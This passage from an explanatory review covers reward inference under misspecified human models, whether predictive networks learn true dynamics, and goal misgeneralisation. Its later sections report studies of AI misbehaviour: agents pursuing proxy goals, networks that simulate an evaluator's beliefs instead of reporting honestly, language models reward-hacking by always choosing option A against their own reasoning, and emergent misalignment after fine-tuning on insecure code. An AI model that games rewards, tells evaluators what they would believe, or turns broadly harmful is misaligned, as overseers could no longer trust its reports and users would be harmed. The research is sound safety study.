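Many behavioural studies suggest that people discount *hyperbolically*, meaning that a day's delay matters much more to them if it starts now than if it starts next month. The dieter from the previous section discounts this way, giving tomorrow's rewards half weight and the next day's a third. If cake is worth 10 and fruit that arrives a day later is worth 16, he prefers cake at the table but fruit when he orders a day in advance.

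Suppose he also makes mistakes, as an entropy-regularised agent with λ = 1 would in a one-off choice. He then takes the cake 88% of the time when choosing at the table and the fruit 58% of the time when choosing in advance. An observer knows what fruit is worth to him but assumes he discounts exponentially, with a factor of 0.9. The table lists what the observer would infer by maximum likelihood from unlimited data.

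| Choices the observer sees | Inferred value of cake | What a helper with a discount factor of 0.9 would serve |
|---|---|---|
| At the table | 16.4 | Cake |
| A day in advance | 14.0 | Fruit |
| Equal numbers of both | 15.1 | Cake |

The true value is 10, and the helper should serve fruit whenever cake is worth less than 14.4. All three estimates are too high because the exponential model can fit his impatience only by overstating how much he likes cake. More observations would not correct this. The estimate also depends on when the observer watches him, so someone seen mostly when close to temptation will appear to prefer it.

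If the observer analysed the two kinds of choice separately, it would infer different values for cake, which shows that the model is wrong. With the right hyperbolic weights, both imply a value of 10. In 2016, Owain Evans and colleagues studied inverse reinforcement learning for agents that discount approximately hyperbolically. The parameters of a richer model can also be wrong. If the observer gave tomorrow's rewards a weight of 0.55 instead of 0.5, it would infer from the choices at the table that cake is worth 10.8. That error is small, but Skalse and Abate leave open whether hyperbolic models are in general as sensitive to a wrong discount rate as exponential ones.

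### Experiments with biased demonstrators

Chan, Critch and Dragan's *Human irrationality* (2021) simulated people with various biases in randomly generated environments and in a driving task. One observer knew the type and degree of each bias, and another always assumed Boltzmann rationality. Using the wrong model harmed inference far more than the biases did, in the sense that the quality of inference with the right model varied comparatively little between biases.

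In one example, a grid has one reward at the top and another at the bottom. A simulated person who looks no more than four steps ahead notices only the bottom reward and goes there. A Boltzmann-rational agent would take the same path only if the bottom reward were not much smaller than the top one, so an observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality infers that the two rewards are similar or that the bottom one is larger.

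An observer who knows a demonstrator's type of irrationality can infer the reward more accurately than if the demonstrator were optimal, according to a finding by Chan and colleagues reported in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022). The impatient agent in the two rooms shows how this is possible. Its choices depended only on immediate reward, so they revealed something that a patient agent's choices did not.

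An observer can also be wrong about which options a person had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) studies this error, and Skalse and Abate report its finding that the consequences are sometimes catastrophic. Suppose a restaurant has run out of steak, and an observer who doesn't know this watches a customer order fish every day. Under a Boltzmann model, each order is further evidence that the customer dislikes steak. The maximum-likelihood estimate of steak's value has no lower limit, even if steak is the customer's favourite dish.

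Rohin Shah and colleagues made the 2019 attempt to learn biases from data that the previous section mentioned. They used demonstrations from several similar tasks and, according to Hong and colleagues, concluded that biases are difficult to learn without prior knowledge of them.

### When does the error stay bounded?

Hong and colleagues have a negative and a positive result. They measure the model's error with the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which is zero if the model predicts the person's policy exactly and grows as the model gives less probability to what the person does. The negative result is that if actions are continuous, then for any set of observations there is a person whose policy is as close to the model as we like but whose reward the observer gets badly wrong.

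Suppose an observer sees someone set a dial to 0.37. People with one very unusual reward might have a habit of choosing settings very close to 0.37. If the range is narrow enough, the habit barely changes their overall policy, but it makes the observed setting much more probable for them than for anyone else. An observer who does not know about the habit will infer a more ordinary reward. Hong and colleagues consider such cases unlikely in practice, because the habit has to coincide exactly with the actions the observer saw.

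The positive result assumes that the logarithm of each action's probability is *strongly concave* in the numbers that describe the reward. This means that it curves downwards at a rate of at least c, whichever way those numbers change. Informally, once someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding never makes them switch to vanilla. Let θ be the true numbers and θ̃ the inferred ones. Then, on average over the data the observer might see,

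E‖θ̃ − θ‖² ≤ (2/c) × (average divergence between the person's policy and the model).

The bound is on the squared error, so halving the divergence lowers the limit on the error itself by only about 30%. Hong and colleagues also show that the divergence is at most proportional to the error in the discount factor or in the person's beliefs about the dynamics. These limits can be very loose. With two actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89, the limit on the divergence is 3.6, but the divergence between a policy that chooses one action 80% of the time and one that chooses each action equally often is only 0.19.

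Their experiments were more encouraging than the limits. In three grid environments, simulated demonstrators either underestimated the 30% chance of slipping in the wrong direction or discounted future rewards too steeply. The observer had to infer how much a goal was worth relative to a closer waypoint worth 1. The error in the inferred reward grew at most linearly with the divergence. Hong and colleagues found the same pattern in Lunar Lander, where the observer had to infer the position of the landing pad from demonstrators who misjudged the engine's power or had not finished learning to fly.

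Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing the game and trained a policy to imitate them. The players tended to allow too little for gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The observer then received a series of models, ranging from near-optimal play to the imitation policy. The closer the model was to the imitation policy, the more accurately the observer inferred the position, and there was no sign that a small error in the model caused a large error in the inferred reward. But each of these experiments had only one unknown number, so the observer could not confuse one component of the reward with another.

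Different assumptions account for much of the apparent conflict between Hong and colleagues and Skalse and Abate. Skalse and Abate allow every possible reward and consider the worst case. Hong and colleagues assume that the log-likelihood is strongly concave in the reward, so only one reward fits the data best. This rules out potential shaping, which changes no action's probability and would therefore leave the log-likelihood flat in that direction, making the strong-concavity constant c zero. The two papers also measure error differently. A reward of 0.001 for A and one of 0.001 for B are almost the same by Hong and colleagues' measure but as far apart as possible by Skalse and Abate's.

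Both results hold in the two-room example. If the observer knows that the reward depends only on the room and that B is worth between 0 and 10 more than A, then c is about 0.0001. If the observer then uses a discount factor of 0.89 instead of 0.9, Hong and colleagues' inequality limits the squared error for the 80% policy to about 0.4, and the actual error is 0.0003. If each button in each room can have its own reward, the same mistake about the discount factor leaves no guarantee. Hong and colleagues warn that someone who relies on their bound when its conditions fail could make a catastrophically bad inference without knowing it.

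## Does a system that predicts well learn the true dynamics?

The same problem arises when there is no agent whose objective must be inferred, only a hidden process that generates the data. A neural network may learn to predict the positions of planets, the moves in a game or the words in a text. It can predict very accurately and still represent the wrong process, because different processes can generate the same data.

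The smallest example is a pair of machines that flip coins. One has a single hidden state and flips the same fair coin at every step. The other alternates between two hidden states, each with its own fair coin. Both produce every sequence of n flips with probability 1/2ⁿ, so no record of their flips, however long, could show which machine made it. The difference matters only if something in the machine changes. Suppose we replace the coin that each machine is about to flip with one that always lands heads. The first machine will then produce only heads. The second will use the new coin only on every other step, so about a quarter of its flips will be tails.

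### Equivalent hidden processes

Both machines are *hidden Markov models*. In such a model, a hidden state changes at random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state, and each state produces visible outputs with its own probabilities. Two models are equivalent if they give the same probability to every sequence of outputs. *Equivalence and Reduction of Hidden Markov Models* (Balasubramanian, 1993) traces the question of equivalence to work by Blackwell and Koopmans in 1957.

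A computer does not have to check all of the infinitely many sequences. Suppose we want to know whether the alternating machine's starting state matters. We write the difference between the two starting points as the vector (1, −1). Both states give heads half the time, so this difference changes the probability of heads by ½ − ½ = 0. After one flip, the vector becomes (−½, ½), which is a multiple of the one we already checked, so we can stop. With n states, at most n vectors can be linearly independent, and Balasubramanian uses this to test equivalence in time polynomial in the size of the model.

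An engineer who can apply inputs to a system learns more than someone who only watches it. Kalman (1963), in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems*, studied systems of the form

dx/dt = Fx + Gu, y = Hx,

where u is the input, y is the output and x is the hidden state. If we describe the state by Tx instead of x, for any invertible matrix T, we have to replace F with TFT⁻¹, G with TG and H with HT⁻¹. The output that follows a short, sharp input is He^(Ft)G, in which every T cancels, so the two descriptions respond to all inputs in the same way. Kalman proved that if the system's laws don't change over time, this choice of coordinates is the only ambiguity among the smallest systems that fit. Larger systems can also contain parts that the inputs cannot influence or that have no effect on the outputs, like a flywheel spinning in a sealed box, and the data reveal nothing about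 these. If the laws do change over time, the data may not even show whether the system is stable.

Language models predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, from an internal vector. Hong (2026), in *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models*, proves that any invertible change of coordinates in this vector leaves the predictions unchanged if the output layer reverses it. A perfect predictor's vector may also contain a component that the output layer ignores. If the model runs forward on its own internal vectors without seeing new data, the error in that component can grow linearly with the number of steps. Accurate predictions therefore do not guarantee that a model can simulate the process internally.

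### The inductive bias probe

If several processes fit the training data, we can find out more about a network by giving it a new task. Zhu (2026) points out in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that "world model" has many meanings in this field. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) define it narrowly enough to test, as a rule that assigns a state to each input, such as the board position that results from a list of moves. A network that has learned this rule should be biased towards functions that depend only on the state.

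Suppose an agent walks along a line of five positions, starting at position 1. The sequences "right, right, left" and "right, stay" both end at position 2. The *inductive bias probe* gives each position a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tunes the network on 100 labelled sequences, meaning that it continues training on them. It then tests the network on other sequences. After repeating this with 100 different sets of labels, it calculates two scores:

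- The score for respecting state, R-IB, is the probability that the network gives two inputs the same label when they have the same state.
- The score for distinguishing state, D-IB, is 1 minus the probability that it gives two inputs the same label when they have different states.

A network that always output 0 would score perfectly on R-IB but as badly as possible on D-IB, so the probe needs both. Vafa and colleagues rescale the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. The table compares networks first trained to predict moves against one that started from random weights. An LSTM reads a sequence step by step and carries a summary forward. Mamba-2, a newer network, also carries a summary forward, while a transformer can look back at the whole sequence.

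| Network | Line: R-IB | Line: D-IB | Othello: R-IB | Othello: D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, random weights | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, pretrained | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM, pretrained | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Mamba-2, pretrained | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

All the pretrained networks predicted legal moves on the five-position line 100% of the time, but none scored perfectly on the probe. Probe scores were high for a line of two positions and fell as the line got longer. The transformer consistently did worst.

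### Othello

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board and flip any opposing discs caught between their own. Vafa and colleagues trained networks on the move lists of 20 million games. The transformer's top prediction was a legal move 99.9% of the time, but pretraining did not raise the transformer's R-IB and lowered its D-IB from 0.84 to 0.62.

Many different boards allow the same next moves, so a network that predicts only the next move can treat them alike. To test for this, Vafa and colleagues split D-IB into two parts. The transformer scored 0.46 on pairs of different boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 on pairs with different legal moves. All five kinds of network they tested scored lower on the pairs with the same legal moves. When they fine-tuned a network to reconstruct the board, its reconstruction was often wrong but still allowed the right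 set of moves.

Evidence from inside such networks is more favourable. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments on Othello-GPT, a transformer that Li and colleagues trained on move lists in 2023. They trained a small second network, called a probe, to read the board from the transformer's activations. When they changed the activations so that the probe would read a different board, the transformer predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. This is stronger evidence than reading the board alone, because it shows that the transformer uses the board information to predict moves.

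A probe might compute part of the answer itself, so the simplest probes are the most informative. *Agentic Large Language Models* adds that a linear probe, which only takes weighted sums of activations, can read the board if it labels discs "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) reports 99.4% accuracy per square for such a probe on a 25-million-parameter version of the network. High accuracy could still be misleading, because one can guess many squares from who placed a disc there, ignoring all later flips. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) calculated this shortcut's accuracy. A linear probe for black and white did no better, but the probe for "mine" and "yours" closed 92% of the gap between the shortcut and perfect accuracy, so it must draw on information about flips.

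The two sets of results are compatible, because a network can represent the board without relying on it when it learns a new task. Its activations also contain other information, such as the order of the moves, and a network fine-tuned on 100 examples may rely on that instead. A network that relied only on the board would always give the same label to two move orders that lead to the same position. The pretrained transformer often gave them different labels, as its R-IB of 0.70 shows.

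Its low D-IB is harder to interpret. The labels are random, so two boards that differ by one disc may have opposite labels. A network that represents every square correctly could still tend to give similar boards the same label, which would lower its score. Pretraining helped on less arbitrary tasks. For example, when Vafa and colleagues trained the transformer to predict which colour had more discs, it was right 95.6% of the time after pretraining and 75.4% of the time when it started from random weights.

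### Planets

The true dynamics of planetary orbits are simple and well known. The force between a planet and its sun is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict where the planets would be next. Its predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999, meaning they accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position. Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from repeating each planet's last position.

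Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the transformer to predict the force on each planet, but its predictions were poor. To see whether the predictions followed any rule, they used *symbolic regression*, a search for a formula that fits a set of numbers. They repeated this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, all wrong. Three did not involve distance. As a check, they applied the same procedure to a simple predictor that received the true masses, positions and velocities, and they recovered the correct law all five times.

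Vafa and colleagues took two precautions that largely answer the objection that the positions did not contain enough information. A light planet and one ten times heavier follow almost the same path around a sun, but the force on the heavier one is ten times greater, so even a network that had learned Newton's laws perfectly could not work out the planet's mass from its path. They therefore gave the network two known forces from every test orbit, which is enough to fix the effect of the masses, since only distance changes along an orbit. They also trained a second transformer on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, whose movements reveal more about both, and the law they recovered from it was also wrong.

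The experiment shows that the network didn't apply Newton's law to the new task. The five formulas are weaker evidence about what it does instead. Symbolic regression returns a formula even for predictions that follow no rule, so the formulas don't show that the network contains five other laws.

Vafa and colleagues contrast their result with work by Lemos and colleagues (2023), who used a network with more physics built in and recovered the law of gravity from orbits. It was a graph neural network, which represents the bodies as points and their interactions as links. Lemos and colleagues also built in Newton's laws of motion, which relate force to acceleration, so the network only had to learn how the force depends on the bodies and the distance between them.

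### Kepler or Newton?

Much weaker assumptions can also be enough. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) first looked for the cause of the failure. The original transformer received each coordinate as one of 7,000 tokens rather than as a number, and at the start of training, the tokens for neighbouring places were no more related than any others. After training, the best linear prediction of the coordinates from these tokens had an R² of only 0.86. Such a distorted representation of space makes it hard for a network to calculate distances, and therefore forces.

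Liu and colleagues trained new transformers on the numbers themselves, adding noise to the inputs so that small errors would not build up. They then varied how many past positions the network received. With 100 positions, a linear probe recovered the shape of the orbit, including the length and width of the ellipse, with an R² of about 0.998, but the force with an R² of only about 0.9. With two positions, the probe recovered the force more accurately (about 0.999) than the shape of the orbit (about 0.9).

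A standard approximation shows why two positions favour the force. For a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + Δt² × acceleration.

A network given only two positions has to compute the acceleration, which is proportional to the force. One given 100 can instead fit an ellipse, as Kepler did before Newton, and continue along it. Both methods describe the same orbits correctly, but their predictions differ in cases the training data do not include, such as a planet that passes close to another star.

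The network with the longer history predicted positions more accurately, because fitting a curve to many points is less sensitive to noise. Choosing the network with the lowest prediction error would therefore have favoured Kepler's method over Newton's. Liu and colleagues speculate that the Newtonian network would do better in unfamiliar conditions. Their test was also easier than the original one. Every orbit had a single planet and the same sun, so the network could learn how acceleration depends on distance without learning how it depends on mass.

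### Hiding the intermediate steps

Changing the training task can have as large an effect as changing the inputs. In *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, Detkov and Thomson (2026) built artificial environments with 1,024 states, in which the actions obey a general rule. In one of them, "right" always undoes "left". A network that has seen "left" lead from state 2 to state 1 can then infer that "right" leads from 1 to 2. But the data would also fit a table of only the steps the network has seen. Detkov and Thomson left 5% of the steps out of training, choosing ones that could be inferred from the rule and the remaining steps.

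Networks that saw every state along a path learned the steps in the data but did no better than chance on the missing ones. Detkov and Thomson then hid the intermediate states on the same paths, so the network had to predict the outcome from only the starting state and the actions. This raised accuracy on the missing steps to an average of 96% for three kinds of rule: actions that undo each other, actions that can happen in either order, and actions that combine into a third. With the intermediate states hidden, the network could no longer learn each step separately and had to combine steps internally.

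Hiding the intermediate states did not help with every rule. No network learned that repeating an action three, four or five times leads back to the start. Networks were also less accurate at filling in a missing step when they first had to infer another. After training on two-step paths, a transformer got 95% of the directly inferable steps right but only 49% of those that needed one more inference. Training on four-step paths raised the 49% to 95%.

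### When can a network recover the true state?

A network can provably recover the hidden state in some worlds. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) studies LeJEPA, a method in which a network turns each observation into a vector. Training makes the vectors of consecutive observations as similar as possible, while keeping the vectors as a whole normally distributed so that they can't all become the same.

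Suppose the hidden state consists of independent, normally distributed quantities, such as an object's position and colour on suitable scales. Between two observations, each quantity z changes to

z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η,

where η is fresh random noise and ρ is a number between 0 and 1. Klindt and colleagues prove that training reaches its optimum if and only if the network's vector is a rotation or reflection of the true quantities, even if the observations depend on them in a complicated, non-linear way. If ρ is 0.9, a linear function of the state has a correlation of 0.9 with its value one step later. For the quadratic part of a function the correlation is 0.81, and for the cubic part it is 0.73. Any non-linear distortion therefore makes consecutive vectors less similar, so training removes it.

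The proof relies on the hidden quantities being normally distributed. Klindt and colleagues also show that no other distribution gives the same guarantee among worlds whose hidden quantities are independent, have a stable distribution and change by a predictable amount plus noise. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover, for example, a light that is either on or off.

A rotation can mix position and colour in every component of the vector. Planning with the rotated vector works just as well if the rotation does not affect the cost function, but it does affect one that depends only on position. *I Act Therefore I Am* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, networks that are also given the agent's actions can recover each hidden quantity separately. They may recover the quantities in any order, and each may be transformed by an unknown one-to-one function, possibly a non-linear one.

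### Do results on small networks apply to current models?

The equivalence results hold for networks of any size, and no amount of computing power can determine from the flips which of the two coin-flipping machines produced them. But the explanation a network learns depends on how it receives the data and what it has to predict, so the failure of one 109-million-parameter transformer is weak evidence about networks trained differently.

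Increasing model size alone did not solve the problem in the settings researchers tested. Detkov and Thomson found that larger networks trained on every intermediate state still failed in their artificial environments. They also fine-tuned language models with between 270 million and 4 billion parameters on facts about family relationships. After training on sentences such as "Dana's parent is Ines, whose parent is Vera", the models could name a missing grandparent only about 1% of the time, compared with 73% after training on sentences such as "Dana's parent's parent is Vera". The comparison slightly favours the second wording, which directly links the two people in question. The models also had to recall these facts from training rather than read them in the prompt.

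Nobody has published the full inductive bias probe for the largest commercial models, which would require fine-tuning each one many times. Vafa and colleagues instead gave three leading models of 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) a planet's positions and the force at ten of about 450 points, then asked for the remaining forces. Most of the predictions were poor. But the prompt did not label the numbers as forces, and the test covered only five solar systems, so it mainly shows that these models did not recognise gravity in unlabelled numbers, though newer models might.

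Large language models also learn from much more than sequences of positions. A physics textbook states that gravity pulls harder on a heavier planet, which is hard to infer from a simulated orbit. Text can therefore distinguish between explanations that fit the orbits equally well, much as observing an agent in a second environment can distinguish between possible rewards. A model that has learned the law of gravity from a textbook must still connect it to the coordinates in its input.

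## Which objective does a neural network learn when several fit its training?

The developers of an AI system often write its reward function themselves, so they don't have to infer it, but they don't know which objective the system learns from it. In *reinforcement learning*, a program repeatedly adjusts a network as it acts, making actions that lead to more reward more probable. If we train a network this way in the two rooms with the place reward, it may learn to head for B or just to press the usual buttons. Both earn the same reward as long as the wiring stays the same, so the reward doesn't favour either.

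*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a system in new conditions competently pursues an objective that matched the intended one only in training. This differs from a failure of capability, such as a delivery robot falling over on an unfamiliar pavement. If the robot instead walks smoothly to the customer's old address, it is as capable as before but has the wrong objective.

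To make this distinction precise, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of an agent's path: that it is pursuing some reward, or that it is following a fixed policy with no goal. They count the path as goal misgeneralisation if it earns little of the intended reward but is more probable under the goal explanation. In a small grid, a path to the square where the goal had been during training was millions of times more probable under the goal explanation. For an agent that had memorised one route and moved at random when it started somewhere else, the path was more probable under the explanation without a goal. The calculation is impractical in large environments, so in their video-game experiments they judged the agent's objective from its behaviour.

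### The CoinRun agent

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent receives a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing otherwise. A program generates new levels, so the agent can't succeed by memorising one. In Langosco and colleagues' training levels, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. An agent whose objective was to reach the coin would therefore have done as well as one whose objective was to get as far right as possible.

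Langosco and colleagues then moved the coin to random places. The trained agent still avoided the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Agents trained from different random starting weights did the same.

The success rate alone can be misleading, because an agent that ignores the coin will often run into it by accident. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava and not to get stuck.

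When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agent went for the coin far more often, and adding more random levels increased this further. Rohin Shah and colleagues, in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spread the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level. Their agent then found coins anywhere in a level, although it had never seen one on the left during training.

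The agent's original behaviour fits at least two wrong objectives, going right and reaching the wall. To distinguish them, Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the wall, and it kept going right in all 114 cases. The network also had a *critic*, a second part that estimates future reward and guides the training of the policy. The critic's estimates were highest when the agent was just in front of the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. The same training run had therefore produced a policy that went right and a critic that gave its highest estimates at the wall, and neither matched the intended objective.

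Three more experiments used mazes:

| Training | New conditions | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a piece of cheese, always in the top right corner | Cheese in a random place | Went to the top right corner |
| Reach a yellow line | A red line and a yellow gem | Went to the yellow gem 89% of the time |
| Open chests with keys, with twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chests |

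Langosco and colleagues expected agents to learn a substitute objective when it is simpler than the intended one or gives more frequent feedback. The agent that collected keys fits the second condition, because it found keys more often than it opened chests. The yellow line case is different because training did not indicate whether colour or shape mattered, so choosing the gem was a mistake only if the designers wanted lines.

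### When correct feedback leaves the objective open

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines the problem formally. Training has *goal-environment ambiguity* between two objectives if exactly the same policies are optimal for both under every training condition. For example, CoinRun with the coin always at the end is ambiguous between getting the coin and reaching the end. An agent is *robustly capable* for an objective over a set of conditions if its policy is optimal for that objective under each of them. An agent misgeneralises its goal if it is robustly capable for the intended objective in training, but under new conditions is robustly capable for a different objective and performs very badly on the intended one.

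Their Lemma 1 concerns a training method that may produce any agent that is robustly capable in training. If training is ambiguous between the intended objective and one that diverges substantially from it elsewhere, the method may produce an agent that misgeneralises. This is because an agent that pursues the intended objective in training and the other objective everywhere else makes no mistakes in training, so the method may produce it.

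The lemma requires the training method to be *indifferent between robustly capable agents*. It shows that the feedback does not rule out misgeneralisation, but not how likely it is. Real training methods are not indifferent. If the method used for CoinRun had been indifferent, some runs should have produced agents that went for the coin, but the agents consistently went right. The method's inductive bias favoured the wrong objective. A method with a different bias might have produced a coin-seeking agent from the same levels.

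Friedl and colleagues apply the lemma to honesty. Suppose an engineer labels pieces of code as correct or incorrect, and we train a network to give the right label. We want an honest network, which reports the label to which it assigns the highest probability. But we might get an *evaluation simulator*, which reports what the engineer would believe. If the engineer labels every training example correctly, both networks give the same answers in training. They differ only on code with faults the engineer would miss, where we would most want the network's help.

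Under Theorem 5.2, an indifferent method may produce the evaluation simulator if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some under other conditions. Theorem 5.1 covers an evaluator who makes mistakes that the network can learn to predict. For example, the engineer might always miss a certain kind of bug that occurs in 3% of the training examples. A perfectly informed honest network would then agree with the labels 97% of the time, and the evaluation simulator would agree 100% of the time. Every robustly capable agent is then an evaluation simulator, so a helpful inductive bias can solve the problem only if it is strong enough to produce a network that gets a lower reward. If the engineer's only mistakes were random wrong key presses, no network could predict them, and Theorem 5.1 would not apply.

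The theorems do not rule out methods that favour honest agents or that give feedback on a network's internal workings as well as its answers. Friedl and colleagues do not propose such a method. They assume that the network and its developers represent the world with the same variables, which may not hold for a very advanced system.

### Training on worst-case regret

In practice, a few training examples often distinguish between the objectives, but they are too rare to affect training much. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) study this case in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. Suppose a mouse has to find cheese in a maze, and the cheese is in the top left corner in 99% of the training levels. If the best possible score in each level is 1, a mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average. Training never finds a perfectly optimal policy,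 and if it stops within 0.02 of the best average score, it may produce a mouse that always goes to the corner. Their first theorem generalises the example. If the share of distinguishing levels is no larger than the allowed shortfall from the best average score, some policy within that shortfall pursues the wrong objective after deployment.

Their alternative is to minimise the agent's largest regret in any level. This rule excludes always going to the corner, which has a regret of up to 1 in a level with the cheese elsewhere, however rare such levels are. The second theorem is that a policy within ε of the best possible worst-case regret is also within ε of optimal after deployment, whatever mixture of the same levels it meets. This holds because the agent can see which level it is in, so some policy has no regret anywhere. The best possible worst-case regret is therefore zero, and a policy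 within ε of it has a regret of at most ε in every level, and so on average over any mixture.

A second program, called an adversary, can approximate this rule by searching for levels with high regret and training the agent on them. If the agent ignores the cheese, the adversary should increasingly select levels where the cheese is away from the corner.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three simulated environments, with distinguishing levels making up 0.001% to 10% of the training levels. In the corner maze and a version of keys and chests, standard training led to goal misgeneralisation until the share reached about 10%. In the third environment, where the cheese usually lay on a dish and the wrong objective was to reach the dish, 1% was enough. Every regret-based method succeeded at 1% in the corner maze, and the most advanced one succeeded in all three environments at every nonzero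 share they tried.

That method had the advantage of an exact calculation of the best possible score in each level. On keys and chests, it did worse than standard training when it had to estimate that score from the agent's own attempts. The agent rarely scored highly in the distinguishing levels, so the adversary's estimates of the available reward there were too low. The approach also needs a correct reward in these rare levels and a way to find or create them. If the training levels include no distinguishing ones, the adversary can succeed only if it can edit a level into one.

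### When the right answer is always option A

Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, set up a similar ambiguity for language models. They turned 1,266 school maths problems into multiple-choice questions with the correct answer always at option A, so a model could earn the full reward either by solving the problems or by always choosing A. They then tested the models on 135 new problems with the options shuffled.

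Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, chose option A 99% of the time and got 26% of the answers right, about what guessing would give. It scored 67% after training on shuffled options. Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 82% to 31%, but larger Qwen2.5 models kept solving the problems after the same training. Size can't be the whole explanation, since Llama 3.1-8B is larger than several models that were less affected.

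Many of the affected models could still do the maths. Qwen2.5-3B often wrote out reasoning that led to the correct answer and then chose a different option. A language model acting as judge found this in 66% of the test problems, compared with 6% after training on shuffled options. A stricter check, which only looked for the correct number in the reasoning, found it in 19% and 0% respectively.

The order of training may have encouraged the shortcut. Mishra and colleagues first rewarded the models for giving only a letter, then for giving a letter followed by reasoning, and finally for reasoning before answering. In the first stage, a model had to solve each problem without writing anything down, so choosing A was much easier. Training that began with written reasoning might have led fewer models to the shortcut.

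The shortcut also affected other kinds of question. In one test, Qwen2.5-1.5B was given a choice between a harmful option and honest work, and it chose the harmful option in 84% of 50 attempts when that was option A, but never when it was option B. This was only one question, but the reversal shows that the model was choosing based on position rather than harm. Mishra and colleagues then trained the models for 200 more steps with the options shuffled. Qwen2.5-3B almost completely stopped contradicting its own reasoning, but two of the three Qwen2.5-1.5B models still chose A for about 84% of a set of 50 general-knowledge questions.

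### Narrow training and broad misconduct

The CoinRun agent learned something simpler than its designers intended, but language models can learn something much broader. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer containing an undisclosed security flaw. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. It gave such answers to a set of selected questions 20% of the time, up from 0% before fine-tuning. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and almost zero for weaker models.

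Betley and colleagues call this *emergent misalignment*. They distinguish it from goal misgeneralisation because the bad behaviour is diffuse and doesn't seem to serve any particular goal. The ambiguity is similar, though, because a model that writes insecure code but is otherwise helpful would fit the training data just as well as one that is generally malicious.

Anna Soligo and colleagues argued in *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (2026) that broad misconduct is easier to induce than misconduct confined to one task. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues looked for training runs that fitted the bad examples at least as well but left the model better behaved elsewhere, and found no strong cases. This evidence is limited, since the paper's conference abstract describes 29 learning schedules for one model and one kind of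 training data. But it suggests that ordinary training does not easily reach the narrow solution, possibly because of how networks store what they learn.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that the misconduct spreads less to prompts that are less similar to the fine-tuning data. They measured the similarity of 822 test prompts to that data using the model's internal activations before fine-tuning. Prompts further from the data drew less harmful answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. The correlation for individual prompts is probably weaker, because they averaged over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the network layer that gave the best result.

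The format of the examples also matters. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as code, and insecure code as advice, while keeping the content the same. Such changes reduced the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average. In some of these experiments, the training data contained nothing obviously harmful. One dataset consisted of unpopular tastes in art and music, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos.

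Some researchers explain emergent misalignment as the model adopting an evil persona. Li and colleagues dispute this, and their best evidence comes from a model they fine-tuned on bad medical advice, which gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. When they removed the direction in its activations associated with its own misconduct, the rate fell to 1.3%. But when they instead removed the corresponding direction found in a model trained on insecure code, the medical model's rate rose to 15.3%. If both models had adopted the same persona, removing either direction from the medical model should have lowered its rate of misaligned answers.

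They also instructed models to act evil and found that, on average, the harmfulness of the answers had almost no correlation with distance from the fine-tuning data. This comparison is less convincing because correlations of −0.66 in one model and +0.69 in another cancel out in the average, so the average does not show that distance was irrelevant.

### Inoculation prompting

In one of Betley and colleagues' control experiments, the answers contained the same insecure code, but the users had asked for it, for example to teach a security class, so the answers were consistent with being helpful. Models trained on these examples did not show the broad misconduct. The researchers concluded that the intention the examples seem to express matters as well as their content.

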